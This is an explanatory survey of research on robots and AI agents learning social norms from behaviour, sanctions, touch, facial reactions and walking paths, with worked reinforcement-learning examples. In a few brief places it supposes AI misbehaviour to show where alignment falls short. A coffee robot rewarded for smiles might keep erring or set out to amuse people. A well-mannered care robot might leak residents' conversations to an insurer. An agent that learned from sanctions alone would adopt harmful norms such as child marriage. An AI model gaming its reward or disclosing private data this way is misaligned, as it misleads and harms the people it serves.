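# Learning social norms through interaction without language in artificial agents

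## What is a social norm, and what is learning one without language?

Artificial agents, meaning robots and programs that take in a situation and act on it, can learn some social rules without anyone stating them. They learn from what people do and where people stand, from a touch or a frown, or from a penalty after a wrong move. Roboticists, computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers have all studied this kind of learning, but they do not always mean the same thing by a norm, or by learning one without language.

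*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces its test of norm learning with the example of a care robot on its first day in a residential home. Residents line up for snacks in a particular way, some routes across the common room disturb people, and there are right and wrong moments to change the television channel. No notice explains any of this. A new human colleague would work most of it out by watching the others and noticing the occasional reproachful look, but a robot that only computes the shortest path to the snack counter will drive through the queue.

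### Habits, conventions and norms

The robot mostly has to learn social norms. A social norm is a shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, which people uphold by reacting to violations. It need not appear in any code or law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) mentions the rules on how near to stand to someone in conversation and how loudly to talk. A sanction is a reaction that shows disapproval of an act, from a frown or avoidance to a formal penalty. The psychologist Stanley Milgram once sent students to jump queues at ticket counters. *Diagnosing Norms*, by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2016), reports that people reacted very negatively in more than half the cases, with dirty looks, spoken protests and even shoves. An onlooker who knew no English could still have learned something from the looks and shoves.

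On Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a social norm on condition that they believe most others follow it and believe most others think it ought to be followed. She distinguishes this from a custom, which each person follows because it meets a need, and would keep following whatever others did. Putting up an umbrella in the rain is a custom, which nearly everyone follows, but nobody blames the person who gets wet. One rough way to tell a norm from a custom is to ask people what they would do if everyone around them stopped.

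A robot cannot always ask whether a behaviour follows a norm, and it may not be able to tell from how many people do it. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) gives the example of a warm day at the beach, when many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. One clue is that people queue in much the same way but eat their ice cream in many different ways. Another is that they queue even though everybody would rather order on arrival. The clearest clue is how others react when somebody pushes in.

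Not everyone includes sanctions in the definition of a norm. Malle and colleagues define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that the others follow it too. They add that a community might never have needed a sanction to keep a norm going. That seems right about what a norm is, but a learner without language needs some observable sign of the demand, and disapproval is the clearest one.

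A convention is a shared way of acting that each person prefers to follow as long as the others do, such as driving on one side of the road. When Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right on 3 September 1967, the change went smoothly, presumably because each driver wanted to be on the same side as everyone else. The philosopher David Lewis modelled conventions as equilibria of coordination games, which are situations with several workable arrangements where nobody gains by leaving the one the others have settled on. Queueing is different, because someone who pushes in while everybody else waits gets served sooner. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) takes the role of sanctions in social norms as a sign of this kind of conflict between the rule and a person's immediate interest. The boundary isn't sharp, since other drivers will insult someone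 who runs a red light even though stopping is in nearly every driver's own interest.

A moral norm is a norm that people take to bind because of harm, fairness or rights, whatever the local custom. From the 1970s on, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators asked young children about acts such as hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school. Would it still be wrong at another school? Would it be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it? By their fourth birthday, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children treated the two sorts of act differently. Hitting stayed wrong everywhere, while the wrongness of pyjamas depended on the school and its rules. (Turiel's word for the pyjama rule is "conventional", which takes in many enforced local rules that Lewis would not have counted as conventions.)

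Researchers disagree about where the moral domain ends. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt argued that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral wrongs than Turiel's definition allows. Bicchieri thinks the boundary depends partly on the person, so that fairness can be a social norm for one and a moral norm for another, and that we can tell which it is from the excuses people accept. A club member who hasn't paid can reasonably say that nobody else pays either, but that kind of excuse is not acceptable from a soldier who has killed prisoners.

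### Three meanings of "without language"

The philosopher Travis LaCroix uses "linguistic communication" for signals that combine by rules to express an unlimited number of meanings, which is a useful definition of "language" here. A frown is a signal, but frowns don't combine into new sentences. Even under this definition, a claim that an agent learned a norm "without language" can mean three things.

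Learning a norm without language may mean only that the evidence is nonverbal. Nobody tells the learner the rule, so it has to learn from conduct, gesture, touch and sanctions. *NormGym* is a simulated community on a grid. When an agent breaks the hidden rule, a red X marks it for one time step, and no other agent explains why.

Or the claim may be that the learner has never been trained on language. Li and colleagues also trained neural networks from scratch in their grid world. They used a separate network for each norm, with a million steps of trial and error and no text.

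Finally, "without language" may describe the form in which the learner holds the rule. Those networks contain only numbers, which they use to compute how good each move is in each situation. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) have also never had any text to learn from, and they learn by watching other agents gather apples and clean a river. But they hold each candidate rule as a formula in first-order logic, for instance that an agent must not move onto a square if the square has apples on it and lies in someone else's territory. The parts of such a formula combine by rules, much as the parts of a sentence do, so these agents arguably have a language of their own.

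A language model that watches silent behaviour meets only the condition on evidence. It has learned from enormous amounts of text, much of it about how people behave and how others judge them for it. In *NormGym*, it also writes its current belief about the rule in ordinary sentences at every step. To guard against plain recall, Li and colleagues use arbitrary norms (called "silly rules" in some of the literature), which are enforced but whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. The model is therefore unlikely to have read the particular rule before, but it has still read about rules in general.

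Malle and colleagues object that an agent which has only learned to behave in line with a norm, without any explicit rule, can express only that a certain action is best in the current situation. It also cannot recognise that two norms conflict, because it has no representation of either.

### Learning from rewards, and inferring them

The networks in *NormGym* learn which actions to take by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. At each step the agent is in some state (the care robot stands behind a resident at the snack counter) and takes an action (it waits, or it pushes in). The reward function then assigns a reward to what has just happened. The agent's policy is its mapping from states to actions, and learning means changing the policy so that total reward goes up. Later rewards count for less, because the agent multiplies a reward by a discount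 factor, γ, for every step of delay. This factor is usually a little below 1.

In *NormGym*, the agent gets a reward for progress on its own task, minus a fixed penalty each time the community sanctions it.

A small example shows how this can change behaviour. Suppose that collecting a snack is worth 10 to the robot, that γ is 0.9, and that waiting takes one turn. Waiting brings nothing now and 10 a turn later, so its value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Pushing in brings 10 at once. A robot that has only practised among dummies that never object will have learned these two values, and it will push in. Now put it among residents who do object, and let their disapproval cost it 8. It pushes in and receives 10 − 8 = 2. It does not throw out its old estimate, but moves it part of the way towards the new result:

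new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the best next action − old estimate)

The learning rate, α, is the fraction of the gap that the agent closes with each update. If α is 0.5 and the robot has nothing further to gain once it has the snack, the new estimate for pushing in is 10 + 0.5 × (2 − 10) = 6. This is less than the 9 for waiting, so the robot waits next time.

The robot has learned to wait, but it treats the penalty for pushing in only as something to weigh against the snack. Each further turn in the queue reduces the value of waiting by a tenth, so after sixteen turns the snack is worth only about 1.9. A robot that had learned the full penalty for pushing in, and so valued pushing in at 2, would then do it. People often keep to a norm even when they are completely anonymous and have almost no chance of being caught, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social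 Norms* (2011) notes. The robot also had to offend somebody before it learned anything. Malle and colleagues would not want machines to experiment on people in this way, and they doubt that simulated practice avoids the problem, because building a realistic enough social world may be as hard as building the norms into the agent from the start.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it. Suppose the robot sees a resident wait one turn for a snack when she could have pushed in. If she had the robot's values and cared only about the snack, pushing in would have been worth 10 to her and waiting only 9. So something else must matter to her, and it must be worth at least 1. The robot cannot tell from this what it is or how much more than 1 it is worth. She may respect the norm, fear disapproving looks, or enjoy chatting in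 the queue.

Malle and colleagues also object that, without further enrichment, the method cannot distinguish actions that benefit the individual from those that benefit the community, or handle norms that apply to some people and not to others. In a classroom, for example, it would classify the teacher as breaking the students' rules.

Watching many people at once helps an agent tell a norm from a personal preference, such as one resident's liking for a chat. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that agents could identify norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan build a version of this into their agents, which assume that everyone may be following the same rules while pursuing separate interests. If thirty residents with different appetites and tempers all wait, that is much better evidence of a norm than one resident waiting.

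### Why manners are only a part of value alignment

Value alignment means making an artificial agent's aims and conduct fit the values of the people it serves or affects. In *Reading the Room*, Hadfield (2026) calls alignment with community norms a central challenge, made harder because norms are vast in number, change quickly and are often arbitrary. Hadfield concludes that agents need normative competence, the ability to learn from interaction which norms a community enforces and to act on them.

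A robot with perfect manners can still do a lot of harm. Malle and colleagues distinguish norms, which are instructions for a particular context, from values such as fairness, freedom and dignity, which govern many more kinds of action and settings. A care robot might wait its turn and keep a polite distance from everyone, but also pass the residents' private conversations on to an insurance company, and nobody would frown at this because nobody would see it.

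Enforcing a sensible rule can also go wrong. *Full-Stack Alignment* gives the example of an AI moderator that removes slurs from an online forum, including slurs that members of a minority have reclaimed and use among themselves as a mark of identity. The moderator needs some understanding of the ban's purpose, which the list of banned words does not provide.

Some norms are bad. *Diagnosing Norms* discusses communities where child marriage is the norm and where people feel entitled to gossip about or ostracise a girl whose family delays her marriage. An agent that learned such a community's norms from sanctions alone would learn this one too, and would have no grounds for objecting to it. By contrast, according to Dahl and Srinivasan (2026) in *Moral Development*, three- and four-year-olds can already disagree with authorities and prevailing norms, and typically say that hitting would be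 wrong even if adults had permitted it.

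## Can a robot learn manners from touch, gesture and facial reactions?

A robot has to turn a frown or a shove into a number before it can learn from it. Roboticists have rewarded robots for completing a social act such as a handshake, treated a push on a robot's arm as evidence of what the person wants, and trained networks to estimate from people's faces how well a robot is doing. The basic methods date from before 2021. Recently, researchers have looked more closely at when people react and how they react outside the laboratory.

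### Rewarding a handshake

In *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2017), a humanoid robot called Pepper learned to greet people by trial and error in places such as a cafeteria, a reception area and common rooms. At each step the robot could wait, look towards a person, wave, or hold out its hand. Its input was less than a second of video, with eight frames each from a camera and a depth sensor, which measures how far away things are. A touch sensor under a woollen glove detected whether anyone took its hand. The robot got a reward of 1 if someone took its hand, −0.1 if it held out its hand and nobody took it, and 0 for the other three actions.

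This was learning without language in all three senses. The evidence was video and touch, the networks started from random values, and they held only numbers. (Pepper did say "Hello" and "Nice to meet you", but these were fixed phrases.)

Waving brings no immediate reward, but with the discount factor of 0.99 used here, a wave that brings someone over for a handshake worth 0.8 would itself be worth about 0.79. This is presumably why the robot learned to wave at a person coming down the stairs.

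Pepper spent about four hours a day among people for 14 days, taking 13,938 steps in all, and updated its networks while it rested. It began acting entirely at random, and the share of random actions was scheduled to fall to 10% over 28,000 steps. On that schedule, the robot was still acting at random more than half the time when the experiment ended.

Three volunteers were then shown new scenes and the action the trained networks chose for each, and a majority accepted the choice in 95.3% of cases. The figure was 85.9% with the camera alone and 82.6% with the depth sensor alone. The robot waited when someone was working on a laptop, carrying things or walking away. When a person stood in front of it taking its picture, it looked at them and kept its hand down. The volunteers seldom objected to the robot's choices, but they might have chosen differently themselves, since several actions can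 be acceptable in one scene and they saw the robot's choice before judging it.

The size of the penalty strongly affected how forward the robot was. If a person accepts a handshake with probability p, and we ignore what happens afterwards, offering a hand is worth p − 0.1 × (1 − p), which is above zero when p is more than about 9%. With a penalty of 1, p would have to be more than 50%, and with no penalty it would always be worth trying. Qureshi and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained five networks with different penalties. Without a penalty the robot always tried to shake hands, and with a penalty of 1 it was reluctant to, a change they describe as going from amiable to rude. A penalty of 0.1 agreed best with the volunteers' judgements. The robot therefore learned who was likely to take its hand from the people in the cafeteria, while the researchers and volunteers determined how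 likely that had to be before it should offer.

The reward is also the same for a willing handshake and an embarrassed one, and the robot may earn it without gripping a hand at all. *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world* (2018), a follow-up with Pepper, says the robot grabs whatever set off the sensor, "hopefully the person's hand". Another version by the same group kept the same rewards, according to the review *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020).

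Body posture is a useful cue for robot arms as well as for robots that walk among people. *HABIT* (2026), which presents training data for robots that handle objects around people, compares two versions of the same control system, one trained on the original recordings and the other on the same recordings with all the faces blurred. In 20 trials on each of six tasks, such as serving at table and sorting waste, the two versions never differed by more than one success per task. The paper concludes that the robot relies on posture, arm movements and the state of the workspace. These cues help it decide what to do next, which is different from learning that it has just done something wrong.

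### Pushing the robot's arm

A robot arm is usually designed to give way when a person pushes it and then return to its planned path. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat the push as evidence that the plan was wrong. In their example, a robot carries a mug too high above a table, and a person pushes the arm down because they worry that the mug will slip and break.

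The robot scores each possible path by adding up features such as its length and its height above the table, each multiplied by a weight. The researchers assume that the person has her own weights, which the robot does not know, and that she is more likely to make a push that takes less effort and leads to a path that scores higher by her weights. This is inverse reinforcement learning, except that the robot learns from a push during the task, without needing a whole demonstration.

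After a push, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the force. The change spreads to neighbouring points, while the two ends stay where they are. The robot takes the bent path as the one the person wanted, and updates its weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (feature totals of the bent path − feature totals of the planned path)

As before, α sets how far the robot moves its estimate. Suppose the robot plans a straight path, 1 metre long, from a cabinet down to the table. At five points along it, the mug is 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 centimetres above the table, which adds up to 1 metre. The weight on length is fixed at −1 per metre. The weight on height starts at 0, so height doesn't initially affect the robot's choice of path. The person pushes the arm down near the start, and the heights along the bent path are 40, 20, 14, 6 and 0 centimetres, a total of 0.8 metres. If α is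 2, the new weight on height is 0 + 2 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.4.

The robot then plans again. The straight path now scores −1 − 0.4 × 1 = −1.4. A path that dips towards the table early on might be 1.1 metres long with a total height of 0.5 metres, and it scores −1.1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −1.3. Before the push, the straight path scored higher (−1 against −1.1). The low path now scores higher, so the robot keeps the mug low after the person has let go.

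Bajcsy and colleagues tested this with ten people and three tasks: keeping a cup upright, keeping it near the table, and keeping it away from a laptop. The learning robot did the tasks better than an arm that gave way and then returned to its path, and it needed less force and time from people. On a seven-point scale, people rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.7 for the other robot, but they did not find it more predictable.

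However, the researchers had chosen the right path for each task and shown it to the participants beforehand, so the participants were not teaching the robot their own preferences. The researchers had also supplied the features. A robot with no feature for laptops would learn nothing about them, no matter how often someone pushed it away from one.

People also push clumsily. Suppose the push on the mug also tips it a little, raising the total for tilt by 0.05. The rule then adds 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 to the weight on tilt, as if the person wanted the mug tilted. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by having the robot update only the weight on the feature that changed most, which here is height. In simulation, a clumsy person corrected this robot at 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 for a robot that updated every weight. In a test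 with twelve people, the robot that updated one weight at a time learned better when both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong at the start. When only the height was wrong, it was better at leaving the angle alone but learned the height less well.

Whether a person pushes a robot to correct it also depends on what they expect of it. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise an arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Without correction, one version of the robot would have succeeded 75% of the time and another 25%. People tended to hold back corrections that the worse robot needed, and were more prone to correct the better one when it needed no help. The researchers had expected people to trust the better robot too much and miss its mistakes. A robot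 that took every push as a sign of error and every stretch without one as approval would have been misled by both groups.

A robot can also learn from when a person steps in to correct it. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that this timing helps a robot guess early on where the person is steering it, but adds little about finer constraints. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) then used 876 corrections from 120 people to train a function that scores a robot's behaviour from moment to moment. They got the best results by assuming that the score falls steadily until the person steps in, and that the corrected movement is better at each point than the planned one. Comparing the two movements was particularly useful for inferring the goal, while assuming a falling score helped predict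 how soon a person would step in, with an average error of about 0.94 seconds in the runs used for tuning.

The function that used both kinds of information did about as well on people whose corrections it had not trained on as on those whose corrections it had. This matters because a robot could hardly learn a norm from signals that meant something different for each person. But everyone in the data supervised the same sort of task, moving objects to a set place, and nobody has yet used the learned scores to control a robot. One person's corrections, such as those about the height of her mug, may also reflect only her own taste.

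### Reading faces

People frown, smile and shake their heads at machines without meaning to teach them anything. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to use these reactions as feedback. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. It earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care. They knew the researchers were recording their reactions, but not why.

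Software extracted the movements of each observer's face and head from the video. A neural network then learned to estimate, from a short window of these movements, which of the three rewards the taxi had just received. The window starts before the event and ends after it, because people sometimes anticipate a crash and sometimes react late. The network gets no information about the taxi or the map, so in principle it can also estimate rewards in other tasks.

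A taxi that isn't given the objects' rewards can use these estimates to infer them. Three rewards can be matched to three kinds of object in six ways. After each event, the taxi raises the probability of the matches that fit the observer's facial reaction and lowers the probability of the others. It then drives according to the most likely match.

Even people found the faces hard to read. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised as coloured squares and tried to rank the objects by value. Cui and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the right order, −1 for the reverse, and 0 on average for guessing. The six researchers averaged 0.21, with scores from −0.18 to 0.57. The network did significantly better than guessing on new episodes from the same seventeen observers. In a live test with ten new observers, the taxi earned more than a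 random policy with nine of them. With seven, it ended up giving the highest probability to rewards that lead to the best driving. A version of the network trained on the taxi also ranked eight recorded movements of a rubbish-sorting robot arm, and τ was 0.70 when the researchers pooled the observers' reactions.

These are good results for such a faint signal, but the observers wanted the taxi to earn money, and the network learned how people look when they gain or lose it. To learn manners, a robot must also distinguish reactions to an act from reactions to its outcome. If the care robot from the last section pushes into the queue to bring a hungry resident her snack, she may smile at the snack while everyone in the queue scowls at the robot. In the taxi game, a bad move always costs money, so the experiment cannot show whether people are reacting to the act or to its outcome.

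More recent work mostly tries to detect robots' mistakes. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, built a system that detects errors while the robot is working, faster than a reactive system, though it uses speech as well as faces. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, filmed bystanders from below with a camera worn around the neck. Their detector did better than standard methods and generalised especially well within the same participant, which suggests that people's reactions are partly personal. The competition series behind *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (2026) is closer to manners. Its 2024 round used recordings of 23 people with a robotic well-being coach, and entrants had to detect the robot's mistakes, awkwardness and breakdowns in the interaction.

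A robot that detects a mistake still has to find out what it should have done. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), the researchers turned brain signals, rather than facial reactions, into a reward. A simulated arm trained on this reward learned to move objects around obstacles about as well as one trained on a detailed reward that the researchers had designed. This result does not show whether brain signals would also register a breach of manners.

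### What is the smile about?

A robot outside the laboratory has to deal with people who are also talking to friends and looking at their phones. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and left it alone with whoever came by. They recorded 39 interactions with 49 people. Some of the robot's errors were deliberate, such as failing to put a capsule in the machine, and others were not. People reacted to 42 of the 43 errors, so there was no shortage of signals. But many of the reactions were just as common when nothing had gone wrong:

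| Reaction | Share of errors | Share of interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |

Suppose the robot thinks it is equally likely to have made an error or not, and then somebody smiles. On these figures, the chance of an error is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.62), or about 49%, so the smile is almost no evidence either way. A shocked expression would raise the chance to about 88%. These estimates are rough because the two columns cover periods of different lengths. Grimaces are even better evidence, but a robot that relied on grimaces alone would miss about four errors in five.

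Cui and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers steered an agent towards behaviour likely to make people smile. If the coffee robot got a point for every smile, it would have little reason to stop dropping capsules, and it might score highest by trying to amuse people. This is a prediction, because Stiber and colleagues did not train their robot on these reactions. Dropping a capsule is also not bad manners, and people may be less inclined to smile at a robot that pushes in front of them. They may also hide their annoyance out of politeness.

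It is also hard to tell which act a reaction is about. People took almost 19 seconds on average to react after they could first have noticed an error, and the delay varied a great deal. By then the robot may be doing something else correctly. Some people objected to things the robot did by design, such as gripping the cup tightly. Others leaned in, smiled and gave a thumbs-up when it managed a step it had got wrong on an earlier visit, so the same correct action can draw praise from some people and no reaction from others. People also smiled at their companions, at passers-by and at their phones.

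A smile can also come too late to count as permission. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (2019), a paper on consent, discusses a robot waiter that clears plates. Diners may show that they have finished by how they lay down their knife and fork, by pushing the plate away, or by leaning back. But a diner who had not thought about it may smile only after the waiter has taken hold of the plate. A robot that learned only from that smile might grab plates without looking for the earlier signs, or for a hand on the fork that means no.

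Stiber and colleagues suggest that robots should take context into account, such as by following a person's gaze to see what they are reacting to, or by giving more weight to a reaction that several people share. Explicit feedback also helps. *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023) describes a robot waiter that was trained to approach people appropriately, first from labels given by online workers and then from the reactions of the people it served. The 21 participants found it more enjoyable and sociable than a version that did not adapt, and it positioned itself more appropriately. But it had learned from both explicit and implicit feedback, and the researchers concluded that adapting to people's emotions alone was not enough.

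In the hallway, people often explained the coffee robot's errors aloud without being asked. They said something informative in response to 58% of the errors overall, 96% when they were in groups and 15% when they were alone. One participant who received a cup with no coffee in it said "hmm hot water".

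## How do robots learn to move acceptably among people?

People passing each other in a corridor usually say nothing and shift to one side, slow down, or walk around others who are talking. Roboticists call the equivalent skill in robots social navigation, or socially aware navigation. The survey *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) describes it as following social norms while moving through human environments. A robot can learn this skill by inferring from people's paths what they are trying to avoid, by practising against a penalty that a designer has written, or by copying a robot that a person has driven by remote control.

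### The norms of a shared corridor

People rarely write down the norms for moving around one another. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) defines a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its own goals while making the experience of those around it no worse, and perhaps better. One norm is to keep a suitable distance. A common standard, based on the work of the anthropologist Edward Hall, sets the limit of a person's intimate space at about 0.45 metres and personal space at about 1.2 metres. People also keep to one side when they pass, and they avoid walking between two people who are talking. At a doorway, someone has to yield. If a robot and a person both do, the robot can sometimes break the deadlock by inviting the person to go first.

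Keeping to one side is a convention, like driving on one side of the road. Walking between people who are talking is more like pushing into a queue, because it may well be the quickest route but the people talking will mind.

How much each norm matters depends on the situation. In a lift, people accept distances that would be rude in a lobby. Francis and colleagues mention a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor, for which speed matters more than politeness. They also suggest that a robot might drive more slowly in a daycare centre than in an office with the same floor plan. A single fixed rule therefore tends to fail. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACME*, note that a robot trained to keep a set distance from everybody may do well in a quiet hall but get stuck in a crowd, because every way forward brings it too close to someone.

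### Inferring what walkers try to avoid

For walking, researchers often use a version of inverse reinforcement learning called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Each possible path has a cost, which is a weighted sum of features, like the robot arm's scores in the last section. Here the features might be the path's length and how close it comes to other people. The model assumes that people usually take cheap paths but not always the cheapest:

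probability of a path = exp(−cost of the path) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(−cost) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra unit of cost multiplies a path's probability by about 0.37. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) uses the same formula to model people walking near a robot, but with a reward in place of the cost, so the minus sign disappears.

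Take two people who meet head-on in a corridor. One of them can pass on the left or on the right, and the two paths are equally long and equally wide of the other person. The only feature that differs is "passes on the left", which is 1 for one path and 0 for the other. If its weight is w, the probability of passing on the left is exp(−w) / (exp(−w) + 1). The robot has watched 100 such meetings, and in 80 of them people passed on the right. It starts with w at 0, so it expects half of all people to pass on the left, and then it corrects the weight:

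new weight = old weight + α × (predicted share of left passes − observed share)

If α is 2, the weight becomes 0 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6. The model now predicts that 35% of people will pass on the left, which is still too many, so the next correction raises the weight to about 0.91. The corrections get smaller until the weight settles at about 1.39, where the model predicts the 20% that the robot observed.

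With only two paths, the observed share of left passes determines the probability of each. A real corridor has countless paths, and many sets of probabilities would give the same average length, distance and share of left passes. The method picks the set with the greatest entropy, which spreads the probability as evenly as the observed averages allow.

The model can also trade the learned weight off against others. Suppose a trolley in the corridor means that passing on the right takes 2 extra metres, and each extra metre adds a penalty of 1. The right-hand path then has a penalty of 2 and the left-hand path 1.39, and the model predicts that only 35% of people will keep right. If the detour is 1 metre, it predicts 60%. People do seem to keep to the convention unless it becomes too inconvenient.

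According to *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers have used inverse reinforcement learning to teach a robot to approach a group of people and to teach a robotic wheelchair to get through a crowded corridor. Later versions of the method replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network, which can combine the features in more complicated ways.

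The standard method models one walker at a time, but people in a corridor adjust to one another. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2024) models everyone in a crowd together, and predicts their movements accurately after training on only a few recorded paths. The weights also vary a lot from person to person, and even between two walks by the same person, so weights learned in one building may not suit the next. The robot can't learn from a weight of 1.39 whether anybody would object to a person on the left, which is one case of a general problem with inferring values from behaviour.

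The same formula can describe what a pedestrian believes about the robot. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) uses a model in which the pedestrian judges how well the robot's movement so far fits each thing it might intend. A worse fit has a higher cost. The model divides every cost by a number that grows with inattention, so a distracted pedestrian is less sure what the robot intends. If "passing on the right" has a cost of 1 and "passing on the left" has a cost of 2, an attentive pedestrian is 73% sure that the robot will pass on the right. Dividing the costs by 5 lowers this to 55%.

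Goyal and colleagues had 45 people walk up and down a hallway past an oncoming robot. People moved more smoothly, and found the encounter less demanding, when the robot's movement showed which side it would pass on than when it showed where it was heading. In a second study with 45 people, showing the passing side still led to smoother movement when people were distracted, though their ratings did not consistently reflect this. So a robot that has learned the right side to pass on should also move over early enough for people to notice.

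### Writing the norm into the reward

A designer can also decide what counts as rude and let the robot learn to avoid it. Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that it is hard to specify exactly how people walk but easy to say what they should not do. They trained simulated agents to reach their goals quickly without colliding or coming too close to others.

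At first the reward did not depend on which side the agents used to pass each other. The agents still developed habits, because two agents that meet head-on both save time if they dodge in compatible directions. They mostly passed each other on the right and also overtook on the right, whereas people who keep right overtake on the left. In an earlier version of the method, two similar agents passed on the right, but two agents of different sizes and speeds passed on the left. The habits depended largely on the network's starting values and the random situations it was trained in.

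Chen and colleagues then added a penalty. An agent lost reward whenever another agent was coming towards it from 1 to 4 metres ahead and up to 2 metres to its right. To avoid the penalty, it had to keep oncoming agents on its left, which means passing on the right. Similar zones covered crossing and overtaking, and mirror-image zones produced agents that kept left. The table shows how strongly each version preferred the right-handed rules when two agents met, and how much time it lost compared with going straight to its goal:

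| Penalty during training | Passing on the right | Overtaking on the left | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% | 0.27 s |
| For breaking left-handed rules | 2% | 14% | 0.30 s |
| For breaking right-handed rules | 98% | 83% | 0.31 s |

The team tested the right-handed version on a vehicle that drove at walking pace through a busy university building. About ten people a minute, including students and tourists, came within 2 metres of it. The safety driver walking behind never had to take over in ten runs, and the team reported that the vehicle generally respected the norms.

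The agents learned a good deal, including how early to veer and what to do when three others approach at once, but they did not learn for themselves that people keep right. The designers already knew that and wrote it into the reward as a set of inequalities. The zones could be rather imprecise, since training took longer but led to much the same behaviour when Chen and colleagues made them 30% smaller. Training used no words, but the norm still came from somebody who could state it. To use the robot in Japan, someone would have to know that people there keep left, flip the zones and train it again.

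*RLSLM* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines rules and learning but relies less on the designer's hunches, because its penalty comes from a formula that psychologists had fitted to behavioural experiments. The formula gives every point around a person a level of discomfort, which falls with the square of the distance and, with the published values, is about 1.4 times as high directly in front of the person as it is equally far behind. The agent then learns by reinforcement learning to reach its goal without wasting steps or causing much discomfort.

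Kou and colleagues had thirty people in virtual-reality headsets take the place of one of the bystanders while the agent walked past, and rate how comfortable they felt. The agent scored 4.21 out of 5 on average, 1.12 points more than the better of two planners that used only rules. When the researchers removed the part of the formula that depends on which way a person is facing, the agent walked in front of the person in 23 of 42 scenes, compared with 5 for the full version.

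This is good evidence that the formula captures something people care about, although the virtual bystanders all stood still, the raters were aged 18 to 29, and the comparison included no planner trained on human paths. The designers still had to decide how much weight to give discomfort relative to a longer walk. When they gave it no weight, the agent took the shortest path regardless of who was there, and with four times the weight they settled on, it made excessive detours. The size of the penalty for an ignored handshake similarly affected how forward the greeting robot was.

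### Copying a human driver

Robots can also learn by imitation, without a reward. A person drives a robot politely through real crowds, and a neural network learns to reproduce the driving from the robot's sensor recordings. This takes many recordings. The thesis *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) reports that no large collection of such drives in everyday surroundings existed, so its author and colleagues made one.

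The *Socially Compliant Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (2022) contains 8.7 hours of recordings of people driving two differently built robots over 25 miles. In two test situations, people judged a robot that had learned from the recordings to be safer and more socially compliant than one using a standard planner that did not account for social norms. The researchers also trained a network to identify who was at the controls from the driving alone, and its success shows that there is more than one acceptable way to drive.

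This variety causes a problem for a network trained to minimise its average squared error. Suppose half the drivers pass a standing person 1 metre to the left and half pass 1 metre to the right. A network that predicts "1 metre to the left" is exactly right half the time and 2 metres out the other half, so its average squared error is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. If it predicts the middle, it is always 1 metre out and its average squared error is 1. The middle therefore has the lower error, even though the person is standing there. In practice, a network has other clues, such as where the goal lies.

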